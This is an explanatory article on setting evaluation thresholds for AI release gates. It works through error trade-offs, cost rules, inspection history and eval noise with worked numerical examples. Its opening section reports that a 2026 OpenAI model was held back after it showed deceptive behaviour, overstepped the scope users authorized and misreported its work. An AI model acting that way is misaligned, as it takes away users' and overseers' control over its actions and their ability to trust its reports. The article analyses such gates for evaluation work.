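# Choosing Thresholds for AI Deployment Gates by Simulation

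## What is a deployment gate, and what errors can it make?

A deployment gate is a rule that turns evaluation results into a decision to release an AI system, hold it back, or refer it for further review. Developers have to decide before release, when they can measure how a system performs on tests but not how it will behave among real users. A gate can therefore err by releasing a system that turns out to be harmful or unfit for its purpose, or by holding back one that would have done well. Researchers can compare rules in a simulation, where they know the true quality of every system because they assigned it.

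### Two holds in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within the scope a user had authorized and in telling the user what work it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", meaning that it stopped before finishing a task less often, and described a trade-off between keeping an agent inside its permissions and letting it push through obstacles.

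Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced several delays, which some press accounts conflated. The delay that made headlines postponed the pretraining (the initial training stage) of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, Amodei attributed it to a higher standard of safety and not to any specific incident. Strictly speaking, this was not a deployment gate, since the model did not yet exist to be evaluated.

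The release decision was separate from the training delay. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing. Johnson described the six-week delay as a release delay, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* both distinguished the training delay from the release pause.

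The public cannot tell whether either company held back a system that would have been fine. Finding out would require observing GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, the products OpenAI meant it for, and the hold prevents that. Jain's quoted remarks include no score or cutoff, so outsiders also cannot check how far the model fell short. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's training delay, that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work counts as ready. This is a reason to doubt that outsiders can verify the delay, but not a reason to think it was unnecessary.

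Even insiders may not know whether a gate decision was right. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and chose to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, some two years after the decision, Amodei said he suspected it had been right but "it's not totally clear-cut". TIME estimated that it had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race he had hoped to avoid had begun anyway.

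### The parts of a gate

In the OpenAI case, GPT-6.1 Astra was the candidate, the system, version or change being considered for release. The results of OpenAI's internal tests were proxy scores, which are easily obtained but imperfect measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters after release. That outcome is the ground truth, here how often and how seriously the model would have overstepped its permissions or misreported its work among real users. The "bar" was the threshold, the score at which the decision changes. With a single proxy score *s* and a threshold *t*, the simplest gate releases a candidate when *s* ≥ *t* and holds it otherwise.

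A candidate is acceptable if its ground truth meets the standard for release, and unacceptable otherwise. The standard differs from the threshold, which applies to the test result. For example, a company might want an agent that exceeds its permissions in fewer than one task in 10,000, and might test for this by counting violations in 500 simulated tasks. The standard is the limit of one in 10,000, and the threshold is the limit on the number of violations counted in the test. A false release occurs when the gate releases an unacceptable candidate, and a false hold occurs when it holds back an acceptable one.

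The candidate for deployment often includes more than a model. For example, Anthropic paused its releases because of its classifiers, which work alongside the model. The same model could therefore become acceptable once the company improved the classifiers.

A high score can count for or against release, depending on the metric. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes guidance on metrics for release gating, lists among the relevant signals the completeness of an agent's activity records, where higher is better, and the success rate of adversarial attacks on the agent, where lower is better. A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities also counts against release. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the safety policy Anthropic first published in September 2023 included such tests. Evaluators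 tested whether a model could, for example, help novices make biological weapons, and the company committed to withholding a model it found too risky until it had sufficient mitigations in place.

The direction of the comparison determines which error a faulty test produces. A test that underrates a candidate is likely to cause a false hold if it measures task success, but a false release if it measures dangerous capability. For a dangerous capability, the gate releases when *s* < *t*, or when the developer has added safeguards that match the score. Amodei's proposal for legislation also takes safeguards into account. The Associated Press quoted him as favouring a block on models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

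A hold need not be final. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6. A gate may also send a doubtful candidate to a human reviewer or to a longer and more expensive test. The referral acts as a hold until the review ends. After that, the reviewer's errors count among the errors of the whole procedure.

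### Cutoffs without a derivation

OpenAI named a bar in those remarks but gave no number. Some published gates do specify numbers. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate for AI agents in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules, and a language model grades the agent's response to each scenario as a pass or a fail. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of the scenarios is "Approved". One that passes at least 80 percent but less than 95 percent is "Conditional" and needs manual review by an authorized person before it goes into production. An agent that passes less than 80 percent is "Rejected", and the gate blocks its deployment.

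Tuan and Sanyal use thresholds of 0.95 and 0.80 in their implementation. They give no derivation alongside these values, and no estimate of how many bad agents would pass or good ones fail. They require a higher pass threshold for agents with more autonomy, but describe the thresholds as engineering inputs, not results. The gate is a proposed design. Their pilot study compared ways of generating scenarios and did not test the gate's verdicts.

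How strict a cutoff of 0.95 is depends on the test behind it. Suppose a gate runs 30 independent scenarios, the size of each test suite in the pilot. An agent needs at least 29 passes, and one with a true pass rate of 0.90 will get them by luck about 18 percent of the time. With 300 scenarios, the same agent would reach 0.95 well under 1 percent of the time. A longer test does not help if none of its scenarios expose the fault. In the main pilot, Tuan and Sanyal planted faults in agents and ran the suites that their preferred method had generated. The suites exposed 40 percent of the faults on average.

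There is a case for publishing such numbers anyway. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, discusses AI companies' if-then commitments, which tie protective measures to the capabilities a model turns out to have. He grants that these commitments are often vague and lack extensive justification, but compares them to an early version of a product, which a company releases to find its defects. Waiting for mature research could take decades, so he suggests that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions.

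Outsiders can judge a revision only if they know what the earlier number or promise was for. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to defining ASL-4, including the evaluations that would give warning of it, before reaching ASL-3. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus under ASL-3 protections without those evaluations. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Without stated error rates for either rule, readers cannot tell whether the change was an improvement or a relaxation. Karnofsky's argument supports starting with a rough threshold, but it does not remove the need to work out what errors that threshold produces.

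### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a gate decides on 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are unacceptable. The base rate, which is the share of all candidates that are unacceptable, is therefore 20 percent. The gate releases 10 percent of the unacceptable candidates (its false-release rate) and holds 25 percent of the acceptable ones (its false-hold rate).

| | Released | Held | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
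| Unacceptable | 20 (false releases) | 180 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 600 | 200 (false holds) | 800 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

An "unsafe-release rate" for this gate could mean any of three percentages, depending on the denominator. Dividing the 20 false releases by the 200 unacceptable candidates gives 10 percent, the false-release rate, which describes how well the gate catches bad candidates. Dividing them by the 620 releases gives 3.2 percent, the unacceptable share of releases, which matters to a customer about to use a released candidate. Dividing them by all 1,000 candidates gives 2 percent, which helps predict how many bad releases a given stream of submissions will produce.

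These percentages respond differently when the candidates change. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for the false-release rate and *h* for the false-hold rate. Unacceptable releases make up *br* of all candidates, and acceptable releases make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*). The unacceptable share of releases is therefore

*br* / [*br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*)].

With *r* fixed at 10 percent and *h* at 25 percent, the results at three base rates are as follows.

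| Base rate | False-release rate | Unacceptable share of releases | Unacceptable releases among all candidates |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 11.8% | 5.0% |

The gate performs equally well in every row. A developer might measure a 0.6 percent unacceptable share on a well-understood product line and expect the same from a new kind of agent that fails far more often. In this example, that estimate would be too low by a factor of up to twenty.

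A poor gate can also look good on the wrong measure. A gate that releases only 10 of the original 1,000 candidates, 5 of them unacceptable, has a false-release rate of 2.5 percent, and its unacceptable releases are 0.5 percent of all candidates. Both figures are far lower than the first gate's. Yet half of what it releases is unacceptable, and it holds 795 of the 800 acceptable candidates. Any comparison of gates therefore has to include false holds, and the choice between gates depends on how much worse a false release is than a false hold.

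In the column of held candidates, 200 of the first gate's 380 holds, or 53 percent, are false. The gate holds only a quarter of the acceptable candidates, but acceptable candidates are so common that they make up most of its holds. Someone who knew these rates, and learned only that the gate had held a particular candidate, should think the hold was slightly more likely than not a mistake. An outsider would need OpenAI's base rate and error rates to make the same calculation for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the test results would shift the answer further.

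### Why developers need a simulation

A developer with a real gate cannot fill in the table. After release, the developer gradually learns which of the 620 released candidates were unacceptable, but real users never use the 380 held candidates, so the developer cannot count the false holds.

A developer can sometimes run a candidate on real cases without acting on its output, which is called shadow mode. Tuan and Sanyal did this at a Vietnamese commercial bank with an agent that screened new customers for money laundering. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. The sanctions list supplied the right answer here, but no comparable list exists for what an autonomous agent would do over months of work for people who respond to it and come to rely on it.

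Learning from released candidates is also slow when the harm is rare. Suppose each of the 20 unacceptable candidates in the table has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a serious accident. The developer would then see one accident every five years on average. With a better gate that let through only 10, it would see one every ten years. Telling the two gates apart by their accident records could take decades, during which the models and tests would change and the accidents the gate was meant to prevent would keep happening.

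A simulation avoids the wait, but it relies on assumptions that may be wrong. The analyst creates synthetic candidates, assigns each one a ground truth, generates a noisy proxy score for it and applies the rule. Because the analyst knows the ground truth of both held and released candidates, they can count the candidates in every cell of the table and try a second rule on the same 1,000 candidates.

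## How does moving the threshold trade one error for the other?

When higher scores are better, raising the threshold makes a gate hold more candidates, both acceptable and unacceptable, so false holds rise and false releases fall. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. A developer who picks a threshold therefore decides how many acceptable candidates to hold to stop one more unacceptable one. Engineers and statisticians have worked on the same problem since the 1920s, first in factory inspection, and their methods also apply to gates for AI systems.

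### Origins in inspection and measurement

Inspectors in the Bell telephone system decided whether to accept a batch, or lot, of parts by testing a sample. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) calls a lot unsatisfactory if more than a specified proportion of its parts are defective. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than an allowed number of defects. The paper defines the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a lot with exactly the specified proportion of defects. Worse lots are less likely to be accepted, so the consumer's risk is an upper limit on the false-release rate.

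Dodge and Romig acknowledged that customers would have preferred a limit on the share of delivered lots that were unsatisfactory. But that share also depends on how often the producer submits bad lots, which can change without warning, so they left this base rate out of their definition of the consumer's risk. The opposite error, failing a lot from a process running normally, became known as the producer's risk. ASQ, a professional society for quality engineers, lists both risks among the concepts that Dodge helped develop at Bell Laboratories.

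Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, wanted a rule ensuring that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", rather than a way to establish whether any single hypothesis was true. An investigator can make one kind of error as rare as desired by moving the cutoff, so they looked for the test that makes the other error rarest at a given rate of the first. For a deployment gate, this means capping the false-release rate and then holding back as few acceptable candidates as possible. Neyman and Pearson gave no formula for the cap and left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, where the answer depends on the punishment and on the danger of letting the guilty go.

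Laboratories and manufacturers often use a guard band, a gap between the requirement and the limit they apply to measurements. They do so because an item that measures exactly at the limit of what is required has about an even chance of violating the requirement if the measurement error is symmetric, as *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106:2012, reissued by the International Organization of Legal Metrology) explains.

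In one of the guide's examples, ball bearings must wobble by less than 2 micrometres, and 4.2 percent of a manufacturer's output fails this requirement. The measuring instrument has a standard error of 0.25 micrometres. To limit the bad bearings it accepts to 0.1 percent of output, the manufacturer has to reject every bearing that measures above about 1.7 micrometres. It then also rejects good bearings amounting to about 7.5 percent of output. The false-release rate is therefore 2.4 percent of bad bearings, and the false-hold rate is 7.8 percent of good bearings.

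A guard band can also lie on the lenient side of the requirement, as when police want to avoid penalizing drivers who kept to the speed limit. If their radar has a standard error of 2 percent and they want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or above, according to OIML.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The size of the gap can be calculated from the costs of the two errors. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that a candidate with proxy score *s* is unacceptable. Let *C*_release be the cost of a false release and *C*_hold the cost of a false hold, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Releasing the candidate causes a loss only if it is unacceptable, so the expected cost of release is *p*(*s*) × *C*_release. Holding causes a loss only if the candidate is acceptable, so the expected cost of a hold is [1 − *p*(*s*)]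 × *C*_hold. Release costs no more than a hold when

*p*(*s*) × *C*_release ≤ [1 − *p*(*s*)] × *C*_hold.

Collecting the terms in *p*(*s*) gives the rule

release when *p*(*s*) ≤ *C*_hold / (*C*_hold + *C*_release).

The limit on a candidate's probability of being unacceptable depends only on how bad a false release is relative to a false hold. If the two errors are equally bad, the gate should release any candidate that is at least as likely to be acceptable as not. If a false release is nine times as bad as a false hold, the limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent.

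In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) proposes a rule of this form for changes to products built on language models. A team ships a change without a live experiment only if, given its test result, the probability that the change fails to improve the outcome for users is below a chosen limit. A limit of 10 percent means treating a bad release as nine times as serious as a needless hold.

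### A worked example with normal scores

To turn a limit on probability into a threshold on the score, a developer needs to know how *p*(*s*) depends on *s*. That requires a base rate and a measurement model (the assumed relation between ground truth and proxy score). In a simple case, the developer can calculate *p*(*s*) exactly.

Suppose that true quality *Q* is normally distributed across candidates with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a candidate is acceptable if *Q* is above 0. Half of all candidates are then unacceptable. The gate's decision depends only on the score *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *E* is independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1.

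The scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2. Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *x*. With a threshold *t*, the share of candidates that the gate releases is

*u* = 1 − Φ(*t*/√2).

Half of the variance in the scores is noise, so the best estimate of a candidate's quality is half its score. Some uncertainty remains around this estimate, and it is normal with variance 1/2. The probability that the candidate's quality is below 0 is therefore

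*p*(*s*) = Φ(−(*s*/2)/√(1/2)) = 1 − Φ(*s*/√2).

The two formulas are the same function, so in this model a candidate's rank, as a percentage from the top, equals its chance of being unacceptable. For example, a candidate that scores exactly at the boundary of the top 10 percent has a 10 percent chance of being unacceptable.

The error rates follow from this. If the gate releases the top share *u*, the risks of the released candidates are spread evenly between 0 and *u*, with an average of *u*/2. This average is the unacceptable share of releases. Multiplying it by the share released gives *u*²/2, the proportion of all candidates that are unacceptable and released. Since half of all candidates are unacceptable, dividing by 1/2 gives the false-release rate:

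false-release rate = *u*².

Among the held candidates, the chance of being acceptable is spread evenly between 0 and 1 − *u*, with an average of (1 − *u*)/2. False holds make up (1 − *u*) × (1 − *u*)/2 of all candidates. Dividing by the acceptable half gives

false-hold rate = (1 − *u*)².

If a false release is nine times as bad as a false hold, the gate should release a candidate only if its risk is at most 10 percent. The risk at the threshold equals *u*, the share of candidates that score above it, so *u* is 10 percent and the threshold is 1.2816 × √2 = 1.81. At this threshold, the false-release rate is 0.1² = 1 percent, the false-hold rate is 0.9² = 81 percent, and 5 percent of releases are unacceptable.

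Counting a false hold as one unit of cost and a false release as nine, the mean cost per candidate is

½ × (9 × *u*² + (1 − *u*)²) = ½ × (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.45.

The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold | Released | False-release rate | False-hold rate | Unacceptable share of releases | Mean cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 0.74 | 30% | 9% | 49% | 15% | 0.65 |
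| 1.19 | 20% | 4% | 64% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1.81 | 10% | 1% | 81% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2.33 | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 2.5% | 0.46 |
| 3.29 | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 0.5% | 0.49 |
| None released | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0.50 |

Under these error weights, setting the threshold at 0, the quality above which a candidate is acceptable, is much worse than releasing nothing. The threshold has to rise to 1.19 before the gate matches the loss from never releasing, and even the best threshold reduces that loss by only a tenth. Because the score is so noisy, a developer who fears false releases gets little benefit from the gate at any threshold.

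The third and fourth columns show the trade-off curve. If *r* is the false-release rate and *h* the false-hold rate, every threshold in this model satisfies √*r* + √*h* = 1. As the false-release rate falls, each further reduction of the same size adds more false holds. Cutting the false-release rate from 25 to 9 percent, a drop of 16 percentage points, raises the false-hold rate by 24 points. Cutting it from 1 to 0.25 percent, a drop of only 0.75 points, raises the false-hold rate by about 9 points.

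The calculation treats all false releases as equally bad, but a candidate that barely misses the standard may do much less harm than one that misses it by a wide margin. Suppose that releasing an acceptable candidate brings a benefit equal to its quality, and that releasing an unacceptable one does harm equal to nine times its distance below 0. The gate should then release when the expected benefit is at least the expected harm, and the threshold falls from 1.81 to 1.22. Most unacceptable candidates that score well miss the standard only slightly, so a rule that counts each one as a severe failure is stricter than necessary.

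### What a better test changes

Moving the threshold picks another point on the same curve, whereas a more accurate score moves the whole curve. If the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.5, its variance falls to 0.25 and the variance of the scores to 1.25. The best estimate of quality is now 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the score, and the variance of the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Setting

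*p*(*s*) = Φ(−0.8*s*/√0.2) = 0.1

gives a threshold of 0.72. The gate now releases 26 percent of candidates instead of 10 percent.

| Noise standard deviation | Threshold | Released | False-release rate | False-hold rate | Unacceptable share of releases | Mean cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.81 | 10% | 1.0% | 81% | 5.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 26% | 1.3% | 49% | 2.5% | 0.30 |

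The false-release rate has risen slightly, but the cost rule permits this because the gate now releases many more acceptable candidates. A developer who preferred to keep the false-release rate at 1 percent could set the threshold at 0.78, and the false-hold rate would still fall from 81 to about 52 percent. No threshold on the noisier test could achieve both rates.

The developer has to recalculate the threshold to get this benefit. With the old threshold of 1.81, the improved test would release only about 5 percent of candidates, half as many as before, because less noise means fewer very high scores. The gate would make almost no false releases, but the mean cost would stay at about 0.45.

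Schultzberg finds the same dependence in a worked example about a customer-support agent. With the risk limited to 10 percent, a change must improve the test score by at least 2.36 percentage points to ship when the test's standard error is 0.5 points, by 2.94 points when it is 1, and by 5.18 points when it is 2. A threshold copied from another team's gate is therefore of little use unless the two tests are about equally noisy.

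Averaging four independent tests of the same kind halves the noise, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of tests. Averaging reduces only random error, so any bias that all four tests share remains.

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) calculates how much testing is worth its cost. In one example, each lot contains 1,000 pieces, the tolerated level is 3 percent defective, and the process normally produces 0.45 percent defective. Every plan in the table below has a consumer's risk of 10 percent. If a sample fails, the inspector examines the rest of the lot, so a false hold requires extra inspection.

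| Sample size | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The smallest sample is the most expensive plan because it sends more than a quarter of normal lots to full inspection. The largest sample almost eliminates false holds, but the extra testing costs more than the false holds did. The cheapest plan tests 170 pieces. A developer who sends doubtful AI systems to an expensive review faces the same calculation, and a longer automatic test may save money overall by reducing the number of referrals.

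Better measurement can reduce both errors without a guard band. In another OIML example, a laboratory that makes its measurements five times as precise reduces false acceptances from about 0.1 to 0.04 percent of all items, and false rejections from about 1.5 to 0.07 percent. Whether the better instrument is worth buying depends on how its price compares with the cost of the mistakes.

### Capping false releases or weighing costs

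The cost rule needs a price for each error, and many developers could not name one with confidence. For sorting patients by severity of illness, *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) recommends capping error rates instead, on the grounds that practitioners find costs harder to choose and interpret. A regulator can likewise state and defend a cap of "at most 1 percent of unacceptable systems" more easily than a sum of money for an accident that has never happened.

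A cap can also hold when the base rate is unknown. Suppose a developer follows Dodge and Romig and allows a candidate exactly at the standard a 10 percent chance of release. In the original model, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the threshold is then 1.28. No unacceptable candidate has more than a 10 percent chance of release, whatever the mix of submissions. With the original mix, 9 percent of releases are unacceptable. If average quality then drops by one unit, 84 percent of candidates are unacceptable, and the unacceptable share of releases rises to 28 percent. The cap still holds, even if nobody has detected the drop, and the false-release rate falls from 3.3 to 1.8 percent. The cost rule would make better use of the drop by raising its threshold by one unit, but only if the developer noticed it.

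Enforcing a cap on an error rate takes more data than one might expect. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for sorting cases into classes of very unequal size, warns against tuning a threshold until the observed error rate equals the cap, because the true rate may still be higher if the sample happens to contain few difficult cases. The review describes how to set the threshold from the ranked scores of known cases so that the cap holds with high probability. In the simplest version, a developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among *n* past unacceptable candidates. The probability that the true false-release rate still exceeds a cap *a* is then (1 − *a*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident of a 5 percent cap, the developer needs 59 candidates known to be unacceptable and drawn from the same population as future ones. A 1 percent cap requires 299, and few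 developers of frontier AI systems have close to that many.

A cap also implies a judgment about how much worse a false release is than a false hold. In the original model, a gate that releases a share *u* behaves as if a false release were (1 − *u*)/*u* times as bad as a false hold. A 1 percent cap means that *u* is 10 percent, which implies a ratio of nine, while a 0.01 percent cap implies a ratio of 99. The ratio also depends on the test. If the noise is halved, a 1 percent cap implies a ratio of about eleven. A developer who can't choose a ratio directly can at least calculate the one implied by a proposed cap and judge whether it is absurd.

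A fixed cap leads to avoidable false releases when the test is very good. With an almost perfect test, the developer could release nearly every acceptable candidate and almost no unacceptable ones. The Neyman-Pearson rule minimizes false holds subject to the cap, so it would still use the full allowance of 1 percent. It would set the threshold at about −0.01 and release candidates correctly scored as slightly below the standard. The cost rule would keep the threshold at almost exactly 0.

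Developers often want a cap because the harm from a false release would be irreversible. If the cost of a false release were infinite, the cost rule would never release anything, because no score in the model reduces the risk to zero. A developer who releases any systems is therefore treating the cost as finite in practice, even if they call the harm beyond price. The more serious difficulty is that the cost may be finite but very uncertain. In the original model, suppose a developer believes the cost ratio is nine when it is really 99. The resulting threshold of 1.81 has a mean cost of 0.90, compared with 0.495 for the best threshold and 0.50 for releasing nothing. The opposite mistake, using a ratio of 99 when the truth is nine, raises the mean cost only from 0.45 to 0.49. When the cost of a false release is uncertain, a developer loses much less by guessing too high than by guessing too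 low.

A cap on the false-release rate is also the wrong kind of limit for a harm that must never happen. If the gate releases 1 percent of unacceptable candidates and evaluates 100 of them over several years, the chance of at least one false release is 63 percent, assuming independent errors. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the developer needs a false-release rate of about 0.05 percent. At that rate, the gate would hold 96 percent of acceptable candidates on the original test and about 76 percent with the noise halved. For such harms, a developer who wants to release anything useful gains more from improving the test than from adjusting the threshold.

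## In what ways do evaluation scores misstate what happens after release?

In the normal-score example, the whole difference between a candidate's score and its quality was random noise. In practice, the difference has four sources. The test has a limited number of items, the judge makes grading mistakes, the score may measure something other than the outcome that matters, and test conditions differ from real use. Adding test items reduces only the first of these errors.

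Suppose a developer tests a customer-service agent on 200 conversations, and a language model acting as judge passes 90 percent of them. The example below uses invented figures to estimate, from that score, the share of real customers whose problems the agent solves.

| Quantity | Value | Error introduced |
|---|---:|---|
| Conversations that the judge passed in the test | 90% | |
| Pass rate over an unlimited supply of such conversations | 87% | Sampling noise, 3 points |
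| Conversations that deserve a pass under the judge's instructions | 82% | Judge error, 5 points |
| Conversations in which the agent solves the problem | 70% | Wrong measure, 12 points |
| Real customers whose problem the agent solves | 64% | Test conditions, 6 points |

If the developer repeated the test on 200 new conversations, the first error, sampling noise, would change and the other three would stay the same. A simulation should therefore draw new sampling noise for every test but keep the other errors fixed for a given candidate. The analyst also has to decide which errors the candidates share. If the judge adds 5 points to every candidate's score, raising the threshold by 5 points cancels the error, but no single threshold can correct a judge that adds 10 points to some candidates and nothing to others.

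### Sampling noise

The standard error is the typical distance between an observed pass rate and the rate the candidate would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar items. For *n* independent items and a pass rate *p*, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In the example, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. An approximate 95 percent interval extends two standard errors either way, from 86 to 94 percent. The developer would need 800 conversations to halve the interval's width.

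The standard error formula is unreliable for small tests. If an agent passes 30 scenarios out of 30, its estimated standard error is zero, yet an agent with a true pass rate of 90 percent would also pass all 30 about 4 percent of the time. The usual confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these intervals are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They recommend Bayesian methods, among others. For the 30 passes, a Bayesian calculation that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely gives a 95 percent interval from 89 to 99.9 percent.

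The formula also assumes that the items are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller recommended clustered standard errors for tests in which several questions share a source, such as a reading passage. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those people usually report.

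*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how the number of templates affects score variation on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics questions from templates. Across repeated draws of a 100-problem test, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. In the 10-template case, the ordinary 95 percent interval did not widen to match, and it contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

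Statisticians summarize this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the score:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *m* is the number of items per source and *ρ* is the share of the variance in results that lies between sources. With 10 variants per template and *ρ* = 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, so the 100 problems contain about as much information as 13 independent ones. The measured loss was larger than this formula predicts. Qiu attributes the difference to the test used for comparison, which was unusually precise because it drew its 100 templates from a limited pool.

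Clustering matters less when the sources are more varied. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories, *ρ* was only about 0.03 for a typical system. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about the same precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Developers can estimate this loss of precision before they run a test. Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems to predict it to within 3 percent for a typical system, on tests covering at least two repositories.

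Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 tasks and five attempts at each. Intervals calculated as if the attempts were independent are about 1.5 times too narrow, so the study uses the task as the unit of analysis.

A developer who underestimates the noise sets the threshold too low. In the normal-score example, suppose the developer believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is 1. The resulting threshold is 0.72 instead of 1.81, and the mean loss per candidate is 0.66, which is worse than the 0.50 from releasing nothing. Clustering can easily cause a developer to underestimate the noise by this factor of two.

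### Errors by the judge

A judge can fail a good output or pass a bad one. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the probability that it passes a good output, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the probability that it fails a bad one. If a share *p* of a candidate's outputs are good, the judge will on average pass a share

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

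This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the judge does better than chance (*Se* + *Sp* > 1).

If the judge is equally accurate on every candidate, the correction is simple. Schultzberg uses a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If a developer requires 80 percent of outputs to be good, a candidate exactly at that standard will have a pass rate of 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 73 percent. The developer can correct each score or compare the uncorrected scores with 73 percent instead of 80. The judge's errors also shrink differences between candidates by a factor of 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, so a true gain of 2 points appears as a gain of 1.7.

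The correction fails if the judge's accuracy differs between versions and the developer doesn't know it. In Schultzberg's example, a new version produces good outputs 65 percent of the time, a true gain of 2.0 points over the old one. But the judge's sensitivity to the new version's outputs is 3 points lower, perhaps because of their style.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outputs that are good | 63% | 65% |
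| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 87% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Good outputs that pass, as a share of all outputs | 56.70% | 56.55% |
| Bad outputs that pass, as a share of all outputs | 1.85% | 1.75% |
| Observed pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25 points. If the developer applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to both versions using the old sensitivity, the apparent loss grows to 0.29 points.

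More test items make this mistake more likely because they reduce random noise but leave the judge's bias unchanged. With 1,000 separate items per version, the noise is much larger than 0.25 points, and the new version looks worse about 55 percent of the time. With 100,000 items per version, it looks worse about 87 percent of the time.

Schultzberg proposes having people label outputs from both versions, so that the developer can estimate the judge's accuracy on each and correct the two scores separately. To estimate the 3-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of 1 point, a developer would need about 3,200 labelled outputs from each version. Without these labels, the developer may know only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between versions. An observed loss of 0.25 points could then reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points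 to a true gain of 3.2.

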